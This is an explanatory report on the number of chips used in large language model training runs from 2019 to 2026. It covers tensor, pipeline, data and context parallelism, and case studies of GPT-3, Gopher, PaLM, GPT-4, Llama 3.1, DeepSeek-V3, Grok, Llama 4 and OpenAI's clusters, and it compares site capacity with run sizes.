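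Tensor parallelism stays inside a server because the links between servers are too slow for the traffic in the bottom row. An A100 can send about 300 gigabytes a second over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs in the same server, but only 25 to other servers over its InfiniBand card. At full speed, the 203 gigabytes would take 0.7 seconds over NVLink and 8 seconds over InfiniBand. The whole step should take only about 10 seconds at the 140 teraFLOP/s per GPU that Narayanan and colleagues reached with a model of this size.

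The gradients, by contrast, take only 0.4 seconds on the slower network. The GPUs can also send some gradients while still computing others, as Facebook's did in 2017. Data parallelism can therefore extend across a whole cluster.

Adding replicas to this layout also eventually stops helping. With 32 micro-batches and eight stages, the pipeline is idle 18% of the time. Doubling the replicas to 96 without enlarging the batch would leave each one with 16 micro-batches and raise the idle time to 30%. Twice as many GPUs would then train the model at most 1.7 times as fast. A larger batch would prevent this, but only up to the critical batch size.

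Narayanan and colleagues tested 3,072 A100s in a different layout. Their model had a trillion parameters and needed 64 pipeline stages, so they divided the GPUs 8 × 64 × 6. Each GPU ran at 163 teraFLOP/s, or 52% of its rated speed. Their closest test to the 8 × 8 × 48 layout used a model of 146 billion parameters on 1,536 GPUs, in 24 replicas of 64 GPUs each, and reached 47% of rated speed.

These percentages include the arithmetic that GPUs repeat to recompute activations, which is a quarter of the total. Without it, the 52% becomes 39%, slightly below the 41% that Meta later reported for Llama 3.1. The tests also measured speed over a limited number of steps, and Narayanan and colleagues estimated that fully training the trillion-parameter model would take 84 days. The 3,072-GPU test therefore shows what the software could do in 2021, but it was not a completed training run.

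### GPT-3's missing number

The table lists large language models that developers actually trained. It gives the year of the training run where a source reports it, and otherwise the year of the announcement.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Chips | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 2019 | 11 billion | 512 TPU v3 | Google's figure |
| Meena | 2019 | 2.6 billion | 1,024 TPU v3 | Google's figure |
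| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Unknown, probably below 10,000 V100 | Inference from the size of a cluster |
| GShard | 2020 | 600 billion | 1,024 TPU v3 | Google's figure, converted from cores |
| Switch Transformer | 2020 | 1.5 trillion | 1,024 TPU v3 | Google's figure |
| Gopher | 2020 | 280 billion | 4,096 TPU v3 | DeepMind's figure |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2021 | 530 billion | 2,240 A100 | Google's figure for a Microsoft and Nvidia model |
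| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 6,144 TPU v4 | Google's figure |

GPT-3, the most famous model of the period, has the least certain chip count. In 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs exclusively for OpenAI, but the announcement did not mention GPT-3. OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports that the company trained it on V100s in "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft" and divided it both within and across layers. The paper does not give the number of GPUs. The cluster is probably the supercomputer Microsoft announced, in which case OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than 10,000 GPUs, since it used only part of the cluster.

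Patterson and colleagues nevertheless list GPT-3 at 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days. The measurements they used from OpenAI covered the speed and power use of the GPUs, the total arithmetic and the efficiency of the data center, but not the number of GPUs or the length of the run. The 14.8 days come from dividing GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations by the combined speed of 10,000 GPUs at 24.6 teraFLOP/s each, so the listing does not independently confirm either figure.

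The measurements establish only the number of GPUs multiplied by the number of days, about 148,000 GPU-days. That could mean 5,000 GPUs for a month or 1,600 for three months. *Carbontracker* (2020) converted the same amount of computation into 310 GPUs for 90 days, but it assumed that every V100 ran at its full rated speed, more than five times the speed that OpenAI measured.

The trend in chip counts after GPT-3 depends on how many GPUs it used. If it used 10,000, no later run in the table used more, and the count fell for at least two years. If it used 1,600, the count rose from GPT-3 to Gopher to PaLM. Any growth rate that starts from GPT-3 at 10,000 chips relies on an unconfirmed assumption.

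### Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG

Gopher's chip count is much firmer. DeepMind trained the model in November and December 2020. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) lists 4,096 TPU v3 chips and 920 hours, and estimates the run's carbon emissions at 380 tons. The paper's figures for power per chip, data center overhead and emissions per unit of electricity produce that total only if all 4,096 chips ran for all 920 hours. The average number of chips therefore equaled the peak, by DeepMind's accounting.

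Gopher also shows that the eight-chip limit on tensor parallelism comes from Nvidia's servers. Google connects each TPU in a pod directly to its neighbors. A pod held up to 1,024 chips with TPU v3 and up to 4,096 with TPU v4, according to *TPU v4: An Optically Reconfigurable Supercomputer for Machine Learning* (2023). Rae and colleagues found that tensor and data parallelism together took up only 10% of the chips' time inside a pod. They needed a pipeline only between pods, and 4,096 chips would fill four TPU v3 pods.

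That pipeline took up 9% of the chips' time with a batch of 6 million tokens, and roughly twice that earlier in the run, when the batch was 3 million. This matches the idle-time formula, because halving the batch halves the number of micro-batches. Recomputing activations was the largest overhead, at 17%.

Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG together. Smith and colleagues describe replicas of 280 A100s each, with 8-way tensor parallelism and 35 pipeline stages, and they timed the model on 2,240, 2,800 and 3,360 GPUs. Two Google engineers, Narang and Chowdhery (2022), report in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that the training run used 2,240. Their figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with Smith and colleagues' description because it equals eight replicas and matches the smallest configuration they timed.

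The timings also suggest why a developer might have preferred the smallest. With 50% more GPUs, each step was only 35% faster, because the batch stayed at 1,920 texts. If each micro-batch contained one text, going from eight replicas to 12 cut the number of micro-batches per replica from 240 to 160 and raised the idle time from 12% to 18%. The added idle time accounts for a little over half of the lost efficiency.

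### PaLM's two pods

PaLM's 6,144 chips were the most that Google had ever used in one training run, according to Narang and Chowdhery. The chips were in two TPU v4 pods, probably 3,072 in each, although a full pod has 4,096. Judging by a remark in the Google engineers' paper on TPU v4, Google probably left out a quarter of each pod because some of the computers that control the chips are out of service at any time. This makes it much easier to find 3,072 working chips in a pod than 4,096.

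Google split the model among the chips within each pod and used only data parallelism between the two pods, which avoided the idle time of Gopher's pipeline. Exchanging gradients between the pods also needed only modest bandwidth. PaLM's gradient is about 1.1 terabytes in 16-bit numbers, so each of the 3,072 chips in a pod would have to send only about 350 megabytes per step to the other pod.

The exchange went over an ordinary data center network instead of the TPUs' own links. Google coordinated it with the software described in *Pathways* (2022), which uses one program to direct thousands of chips. In earlier tests, models split between two separate groups of TPUs had trained about as fast as on a single group. PaLM reached 57.8% of its chips' rated speed, again counting recomputed activations, compared with 52% in Narayanan and colleagues' test on half as many chips.

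## Runs of ten thousand chips and more, 2022 to 2024

Google published PaLM's exact chip count in 2022. Over the next two years, training runs passed 10,000 chips, but OpenAI and Google stopped giving numbers for their best models. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that technical reports of the time mostly compared model performance and left out the infrastructure. The detailed figures from these years come from Meta, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

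### GPT-4's leaked figure

OpenAI has never confirmed how many chips it used to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The usual figure of 20,000 to 25,000 A100s comes from *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel and Wong (2023) based on information gathered "from many sources". The article was behind a paywall, but its contents soon leaked on Twitter and Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

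The leaked version gave about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, a utilization of 32% to 36%, and a total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations. In 2024 SemiAnalysis gave the same total and duration but only about 20,000 A100s. An A100 is rated at 312 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 25,000 would have needed a utilization of 32% to 35%, in line with the leak, and 20,000 would have needed 40% to 44%. The leaked cost of $63 million also fits the higher count better, because at the leak's assumed price of $1 per A100-hour it pays for 105 days on 25,000 GPUs or 131 days on 20,000.

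The total number of operations is also consistent with the rest of the leak. The Decoder lists 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token, and 13 trillion tokens of training data. At six operations per parameter per token, the two experts account for 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The rest of the total would correspond to about 54 billion parameters that every token uses. Together with the 16 experts, these add up to the leaked model size of 1.8 trillion parameters. This makes it unlikely that the numbers were carelessly invented, but whoever compiled them may have calculated some from others. Both chip counts come from SemiAnalysis, so one can't be used to confirm the other.

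### Gemini Ultra's missing total

Google disclosed more about how it trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, but did not give the number of chips. *Gemini* (2023) describes "a large fleet" of TPU v4 chips in several data centers. As with PaLM, Google used only data parallelism between pods. Training was synchronous, so the data centers had to exchange gradients at every step. The description implies at least two pods, which together hold 8,192 chips when full, but gives no upper limit. Google called the run a significant increase in scale over PaLM 2, but had not published a chip count for that model either.

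A few months later Google gave an exact count for a much less important model, a small open one with 7 billion parameters. *Gemma* (2024) reports that Google trained it on 4,096 TPU v5e chips in 16 pods of 256. Each pod held 16 copies of the model, with each copy split across 16 chips. Google used two thirds as many chips for Gemma as for PaLM, which had 77 times as many parameters.

Epoch AI's *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were the two most expensive training runs announced by then, at $40 million and $30 million. That makes them strong candidates for the highest chip counts of 2022 and 2023, but neither count has been confirmed.

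### MegaScale: a speed test and a real run

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built MegaScale to train language models on more than 10,000 GPUs. The best-known result in Jiang and colleagues' paper is a utilization of 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs, which came from a speed test with a 175-billion-parameter model, not a completed training run. ByteDance also used MegaScale for several weeks to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on trillions of tokens. The paper doesn't name this model and gives the chip count only as "more than 10,000 GPUs", but it is direct evidence from a developer that a real training run had passed 10,000 chips.

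In the speed test, the number of GPUs grows while the batch stays at 6,144 texts. The table compares MegaScale with Nvidia's Megatron-LM software.

| GPUs | Days to train on 300 billion tokens, MegaScale | Utilization, MegaScale | Utilization, Megatron-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 6.53 | 59.1% | 48.7% |
| 6,144 | 3.37 | 57.3% | 47.8% |
| 8,192 | 2.64 | 54.9% | 43.3% |
| 12,288 | 1.75 | 55.2% | 41.2% |

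MegaScale trained the model 3.7 times as fast with four times as many GPUs. In another test, with a 530-billion-parameter model, ByteDance increased the batch size in proportion to the number of GPUs, and training speed rose almost proportionally. Most of the efficiency loss in the table therefore comes from splitting the same batch across more GPUs.

MegaScale's lead over Megatron-LM came partly from changes to the model itself, not just better software. On 256 GPUs, its utilization was 17.6 percentage points higher. Running the attention and feed-forward blocks side by side and letting each token draw only on nearby tokens accounted for 5.6 of those points. Sending data while the GPUs were computing accounted for another 6.2.

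### The layout of Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is the best documented large run of the period. Meta published its layout and speed at each stage, and *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) later explained the choices behind them.

| | 8,192 GPUs | 16,384 GPUs | 16,384 GPUs, long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per text | 8,192 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
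| Tensor parallelism | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Context parallelism | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Pipeline parallelism | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Data parallelism | 64 | 128 | 8 |
| Texts per data-parallel group | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| TeraFLOP/s per GPU | 430 | 400 | 380 |
| Utilization | 43% | 41% | 38% |

The batch largely determined the layout. It held 2,048 texts of 8,192 tokens, so 16,384 GPUs had only one text for every eight GPUs. Without a pipeline, each replica would have needed at least eight GPUs, or some replicas would have sat idle. Eight was also the maximum, because Meta's servers held eight GPUs each and tensor parallelism is too slow between servers.

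Eight GPUs can't hold 405 billion parameters and their training data in memory, so Meta used a pipeline of 16 stages, which made each replica 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs. Meta could instead have sharded everything across the replicas and fetched each layer's parameters when needed. With one text per replica, a GPU would then have done 8,192 operations for every byte of parameters it received. An H100 can do nearly 20,000 in the time its network connection takes to deliver a byte, so the GPUs would have spent more than half their time waiting.

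Meta lists the four kinds of parallelism in the order tensor, context, pipeline, data. GPUs in the same tensor-parallel group are closest together, and those that share only data parallelism can be farthest apart. Tensor parallelism comes first because it requires the most frequent exchanges, and data parallelism comes last because it needs only one round of exchanges per training step. Context parallelism moves about as much data as pipeline parallelism. It comes earlier because a whole group of GPUs has to exchange data in every layer and wait for the result, while a pipeline passes data between only two GPUs at a time.

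The order suited Meta's network, which had full bandwidth within each block of 3,072 GPUs but only a seventh as much between blocks. A block could hold 24 replicas of 128 GPUs, so only data-parallel traffic needed to travel between blocks.

### Context parallelism

Near the end of pretraining, Meta trained the model on texts of up to 131,072 tokens so that it could handle long documents. Each batch had the same number of tokens as before, but only 128 texts. With the old layout, each of the 128 replicas would have received one text per batch, leaving its 16-stage pipeline idle about 94% of the time.

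Context parallelism divides each text among several GPUs. Meta split every long text 16 ways, so each GPU still handled 8,192 tokens. The 128 replicas now worked in eight groups of 16, and each group received 16 texts, enough to keep the pipeline as full as with short texts.

Only the attention blocks need extra communication, because each token's result there depends on the tokens before it. The GPUs therefore share their keys and values through an all-gather. Keys and values are the numbers attention uses to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each GPU then computes attention for its own tokens.

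Attention takes more work for later tokens because more text comes before them, so giving the first GPU the start of the text and the last GPU the end would divide the work unevenly. Suppose two GPUs share a text cut into four equal chunks, which take 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 units of attention work. If the first GPU takes chunks one and four and the second takes two and three, each has 4 units. Meta paired chunks in the same way, with 32 chunks and 16 GPUs.

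In practice, the work was not perfectly balanced across GPUs. Meta packed several documents into one text and blocked attention between them, so a GPU whose tokens belonged to short documents had less to compute. When Chu and colleagues profiled a long-text job on about 8,000 GPUs, the slowest GPU spent 1.44 times as long computing as the fastest. Context-parallel communication took up 7.6% of the elapsed time, and about two thirds of that time was spent waiting for the slowest GPU in the group.

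### Why utilization fell from 43% to 41%

When Meta moved from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, it doubled the number of copies of the model but kept the batch size the same. Each copy then processed 16 texts per step instead of 32, so its pipeline was idle for more of each step.

Like Narayanan and colleagues, Meta had reduced the idle time by splitting each GPU's share of the model into separate pieces, in this case eight. With *p* stages, *m* micro-batches and *v* pieces per GPU, the ratio of idle time to working time is

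(*p* − 1)/(*v* × *m*)

For 16 stages and eight pieces, this gives 15/(8 × 32), or 5.9%, with 32 texts and 11.7% with 16. Chu and colleagues report 5% and 12%. That increase should lower the speed of each GPU by about 6%. The actual fall was 7%, from 430 to 400 teraFLOP/s, so the pipeline accounts for nearly all of the loss. Doubling the number of GPUs made training 1.86 times as fast.

A larger batch would have avoided this, but according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta started with about 4 million tokens per batch to keep training stable. It doubled the batch size twice, the second time after 2.87 trillion tokens. At the initial size, 128 replicas would have had only eight texts each, half the number of pipeline stages. The number of GPUs that Meta could use efficiently therefore grew during the run.

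### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. In DeepSeek's own tests it was the strongest open base model, ahead of Llama 3.1 405B. Yet the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training used only 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between GPUs. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on the whole cluster, excluding earlier research and test runs.

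The two runs can be compared using the formula for estimating chip counts. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Effect on DeepSeek's chip count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 11.6 times lower |
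| TeraFLOP/s per GPU | 400 | 343 | 1.17 times higher |
| Days at full size | 67 | 54 | 1.24 times higher |
| GPUs | 16,384 | 2,048 | 8 times lower |

The smaller amount of compute more than accounts for the difference. The number of tokens was nearly the same, so almost all of the reduction in compute comes from using 37 billion parameters per token instead of 405 billion.

Sparse experts made that possible in such a large model. Most layers have one expert that processes every token and 256 others, of which eight process each token. If every token had used all 671 billion parameters, training would have taken 18 times as many operations, or about 37,000 GPUs for the same 54 days. This comparison overstates the saving for a given level of quality, because a model that used all its parameters would probably have been better. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, which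 alone would have made the GPUs spend about as long communicating as computing. It therefore limited each token to four servers and scheduled the communication to overlap with computation. Meta had chosen not to use experts in Llama 3.1, to keep training stable.

Low-precision arithmetic had a smaller effect. DeepSeek did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a GPU's speed. An 8-bit format covers such a narrow range that one unusually large value can spoil the scaling of all the others. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups and added up the results at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

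8-bit arithmetic at most halved the number of GPUs that DeepSeek needed for a 54-day run, from 4,096 to 2,048. The saving was probably smaller, because some operations stayed at higher precision and communication occupied part of each GPU. By this estimate, DeepSeek's GPUs did less useful arithmetic per second than Meta's did in 16-bit. The 8-bit format helped offset the overheads of a sparse model on slower links, but it isn't why DeepSeek needed fewer chips than Meta.

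DeepSeek also avoided Meta's pipeline problem because it used few GPUs and a large batch, which grew to 15,360 texts of about 4,000 tokens each. It used no tensor parallelism, so its 2,048 GPUs formed 128 pipelines of 16 GPUs. Each pipeline processed 120 texts per step, compared with 16 for Llama.

A chip count therefore reflects the amount of arithmetic and the developer's deadline as well as the quality of the model. Llama 3.1 would have taken about 500 days to train on 2,048 H100s, even at the 430 teraFLOP/s per chip that Meta reached on the smaller cluster. Google used twice as many chips as DeepSeek, though much slower ones, to train the 7-billion-parameter Gemma.

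## Sites and runs of 100,000 chips, 2024 to 2026

Meta used 16,384 GPUs for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. Two months later, Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data center with 100,000. Several sites have since grown to hundreds of thousands of chips, but no developer clearly stated that it had pretrained one model on more than 100,000 until OpenAI did in September 2026. For most of the runs in between, the published number is the chip count of a site, and the size of the run has to be inferred from other evidence.

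### Grok 3 and the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus

xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, is called Colossus. It had 100,000 GPUs when it came online in September 2024 and passed 200,000 in May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

xAI had trained its previous model, Grok 2, on rented or borrowed capacity that proved hard to use. Fortune (2024) put that run at around 15,000 H100s. But in Business Today's account of the Grok 3 launch, an xAI engineer recalled that cooling and power problems had left barely 8,000 chips running at a time. Musk added that it was more like 6,500 "effective" GPUs, at 80% efficiency. Since 80% of 8,000 is 6,400, Musk was probably discounting the same 8,000 chips. Grok 2's chip count was therefore about half the number in the press.

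xAI announced Grok 3 in February 2025. The announcement, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), names Colossus as the place of training and puts the compute at 10 times that of earlier leading models. It does not give the number of GPUs in the run. The figure of 200,000 appears only in a sentence about the larger models that xAI was preparing to train next. Social Media Today nevertheless gave 200,000 as the number of GPUs reportedly used for Grok 3.

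The construction dates make it unlikely that xAI used 200,000 GPUs throughout Grok 3's pretraining. xAI needed 122 days to get the first 100,000 GPUs running and another 92 to reach 200,000, and it finished pretraining in early January 2025, according to Teslarati. Even if xAI began the expansion as soon as the first 100,000 were running in early September, it had all 200,000 only from early December, for about the last month of pretraining.

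The other common figure, 100,000 chips, is also an inference. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* has it in the headline but derives it from the timing. Musk's post gave only the amount of compute, 10 times Grok 2's. If Grok 2 used 8,000 chips and the two runs were equally long and efficient, Grok 3 needed 80,000. A run twice as long would have needed 40,000.

### Grok 4's reinforcement learning

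In July 2025, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) stated that the company used Colossus, "our 200,000 GPU cluster", for reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". In this later stage of training, the model attempts problems, software scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts, which many groups of chips can do independently. Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job for its model MAI-Thinking-1 used 4,096 GPUs to generate attempts and only 768 to update the parameters. DeepMind split AlphaZero's chips similarly in 2017, using most of them only to play games. If xAI had split 200,000 GPUs in Microsoft's proportions, about 32,000 would have updated the parameters. xAI's announcement does not give the split or state that all 200,000 worked on reinforcement learning at once. The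 phrase "at pretraining scale" most naturally refers to the amount of compute.

R&D World quotes Musk as claiming a larger increase, "100 times more training than Grok 2" for Grok 4, with a factor of ten for each generation. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's total at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and lists it as the largest known training run by compute. If Musk's ratio covered all training compute, Grok 2 would have taken about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which 8,000 H100s would finish in 18 days at the 400 teraFLOP/s per chip that Meta reached with Llama 3.1. That is very short for a company's leading model, so the second factor of ten, from Grok 3 to Grok 4, probably applied to reinforcement learning alone. A slide at the launch also showed equal amounts of pretraining for Grok 3 and Grok 4.

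These figures allow a rough estimate of how many chips Grok 3 needed. If half of Grok 4's total was pretraining and half was reinforcement learning, pretraining took 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations for both Grok 3 and Grok 4. About 120 days passed between the opening of Colossus and early January. To finish in that time at Meta's speed per chip, xAI would have needed an average of 60,000 H100s. With 100,000, it would have needed 72 days.

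Grok 3 therefore plausibly used 60,000 to 100,000 GPUs, which would be more than any pretraining run that a developer documented before 2026. The weak point of this estimate is Epoch AI's total, because the calculation is circular if Epoch AI based that total partly on the size of Colossus.

### Llama 4: a cluster of 100,000 and a job of 32,000

In October 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that the company was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s. The article *Grok 3 Scales Up* treated the size of this cluster as the size of the training run, describing the 200,000 GPUs at Colossus as double the number Meta used to train Llama 4.

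Meta's engineers have published much smaller numbers. Their papers describe a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs and one short experiment on 98,000 about keeping a job running when hardware fails. Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 also gives a figure of 32,000 GPUs for pretraining Behemoth, the largest model in the family.

Zuckerberg's statement is compatible with this, because he was talking about a cluster and several models, and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has room for three jobs of 32,000. The best figure for Llama 4 is therefore about 32,000 GPUs, twice the count for Llama 3.1 and a third of the cluster. The experiment on 98,000 GPUs shows that Meta could run one job across nearly the whole cluster, but not that it trained a model that way.

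### OpenAI: 50,000, 75,000 and more than 100,000

The clearest evidence of how OpenAI's runs grew comes from *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, a May 2026 paper by Araujo, Chow and other engineers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several chip companies. It describes the system that connects OpenAI's largest clusters and, to show how that system copes with faults, plots measurements from two pretraining jobs, one on 50,000 GPUs and one on 75,000. The smaller job, and probably the larger one too, ran on Nvidia's GB200 systems.

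OpenAI rarely publishes GPU counts, but these are unusually trustworthy. They label graphs of network traffic and lost data, so each describes GPUs that were working on a single job, and the researchers had no reason to exaggerate them. Araujo and colleagues call the 50,000-GPU job a production job. They do not use that term for the 75,000-GPU job, but it ran long enough for OpenAI to reboot four failing switches during it. The paper does not connect either job to a named model.

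GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. Brockman said it was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs but did not specify the stage of training. In a briefing before the release, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told journalists that the company had used more than 100,000 GPUs for pretraining for the first time, at its Stargate data center in Texas, as 吕 (2026) reported in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Because Astra's figure is for pretraining, it is comparable with those for Llama 3.1 and PaLM, unlike Grok 4's figure, which is for reinforcement learning.

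"First" also fits the earlier paper, since both of its jobs used fewer than 100,000 GPUs. But the three numbers may not come from three different models. Meta doubled the number of GPUs partway through pretraining Llama 3.1. If OpenAI did something similar, the 75,000-GPU job might have been an early phase of Astra's run.

Huang's "400K GPUs coming online next" does not belong in this series because the chips were not yet switched on, and Huang did not assign them to a run in his post.

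### Google, Anthropic and Microsoft

Google still describes its training runs without giving total chip counts. Its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes synchronous training across multiple pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, in more than one data center. Two full pods hold 17,920 chips. The true number could be several times higher, or somewhat lower if Google left part of each pod out of the run, as it probably did with PaLM.

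The available figures for Anthropic are for capacity. Epoch AI lists the Amazon campus that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest known AI data center, with computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s and about 1.1 gigawatts of power. At the end of 2025, this campus, the Project Rainier site, had 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equal to only 470,000 H100s. If Amazon has added only Trainium2 chips since then, the campus now has more than a million.

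Colossus may have overtaken it. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 670,000 accelerators and 1.29 gigawatts for the Memphis campus in September 2026. The two rankings may differ because one counts Colossus as a single site and the other as several data centers.

Microsoft's technical report gives exact numbers for a much smaller run. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1, the model underlying MAI-Thinking-1, on 8,192 GB200 GPUs in one cluster. The last stage, on long texts, used only 4,096. MAI-Base-1 has a trillion parameters but uses 35 billion for each token, and Microsoft trained it on 30 trillion tokens in the main stage. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B. The main run took about three weeks.

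Microsoft's previous model, MAI-1, had used about 15,000 H100s. The next model used almost half fewer chips, but their combined computing power was higher, at about 20,700 H100-equivalents.

### Sites and runs side by side

The table sets the installed chips at each site beside the largest run that a developer or its engineers have documented there.

| Date | Site | Chips installed | Largest documented run | Who says so | Kind of run |
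|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus, xAI | 100,000 | Grok 3, no count given | SiliconANGLE for the site, xAI for the run | Pretraining |
| October 2024 | Meta's Llama 4 cluster | More than 100,000 | About 32,000 | Zuckerberg for the cluster, Meta's engineers for the run | Pretraining |
| Not given | Meta, large-scale experiment | Not given | 98,000 | Meta's engineers | Test |
| May to July 2025 | Colossus, xAI | More than 200,000 | Grok 4, up to 200,000 | xAI | Reinforcement learning |
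| 2025 | Several Google data centers | Not given | Gemini 2.5, at least two TPU v5p pods | Google | Pretraining |
| End of 2025 | New Carlisle, used by Anthropic | About 700,000 Trainium2 | None | Epoch AI's estimate | – |
| 2025 or 2026 | Microsoft, one site | Not given | MAI-Base-1, 8,192 | Microsoft | Pretraining |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, large cluster | Not given | 75,000 | Araujo and colleagues | Pretraining |
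| September 2026 | Stargate, Texas, OpenAI | Not given | GPT-6 Astra, more than 100,000 | Brockman and Clark of OpenAI | Pretraining |
| September 2026 | Colossus campus, SpaceX | About 670,000 | None | Epoch AI's estimate, in Heffernan | – |

Few rows have a firm number in both columns. Companies announce sites to investors, customers and recruits, but mostly disclose run sizes in engineering papers. Only Meta's cluster allows a direct comparison for pretraining, and the run used about a third of its chips.

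### Where the other chips go

A leading developer puts less than half of its computing power into its largest training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power, in H100-equivalents, five American companies were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
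| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta because their companies also use chips for many other purposes. Much of Google's capacity goes to outside customers or other internal work, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) points out. The estimate for OpenAI is firmer because the company has disclosed its total power use for three years in a row.

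If Astra's 100,000 GPUs were GB200s, they were equivalent to 253,000 H100s, or 15% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. The share was probably lower by the time of the run, because OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025.

Serving users takes the largest part of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and answering requests from around a billion users. Half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents leaves about 870,000 for research and development.

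In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to trying out ideas rather than to the final training runs of released models, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. If this still held in 2025, OpenAI's final runs together had the equivalent of fewer than 435,000 H100s available, or about 170,000 GB200 GPUs. A single run on 100,000 GB200s would have taken more than half of that. These figures are averages, and a company can concentrate its chips on one run for a few months, but the estimate shows why even a developer with capacity equal to 1.7 million H100s can find it hard to commit 100,000 chips to one run.

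The largest sites also run several jobs at once. Araujo and colleagues describe supercomputers that each handle multiple training jobs simultaneously. In April 2026 Musk announced that Colossus II, xAI's newer group of data centers, was training seven models at once, the largest with 10 trillion parameters, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Even if those seven jobs had shared all 670,000 accelerators that Epoch AI counted on the whole campus five months later, they would have averaged fewer than 96,000 each, though one job could have been much larger than the others.

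Another company may be using some of the chips at a site. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, agreed in May to give Anthropic access to about 325,000 GPUs across its Colossus data centers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*). That is almost half of Epoch AI's September count. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. Adding up "Anthropic's chips" and "xAI's chips" from site announcements would count many of them twice.

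Every large run also needs spare machines, because operators remove broken ones from a running job and the job would have to shrink without replacements. In one incident described in the OpenAI paper, a faulty optical part briefly cut links to four machines, only three of which belonged to the 50,000-GPU job. The fourth may have been a spare, under repair or working on something else.

The chips at a new site start work later than the building does, as SemiAnalysis notes in its estimates for Colossus II, so a developer may have only some of its planned chips for a time. Suppose it has 50,000 of a planned 100,000 GPUs and wants to begin a run that would take four months on those 50,000. It can start at once or wait for the rest. If the rest arrive after three months, waiting and then using all 100,000 would finish the run in five months, a month later than starting immediately. The developer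 could also add the new GPUs partway through the run, but it would have to change how the model and the batch are divided, and the larger number of replicas might need a larger batch to stay efficient.

Chips of different generations are hard to combine in one synchronous run. If a job gave equal work to H100s and GB200s, the GB200s would finish in about 40% of the time the H100s took and then sit idle. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but then they have to balance every step of the job across two kinds of machine with different memory and networks.

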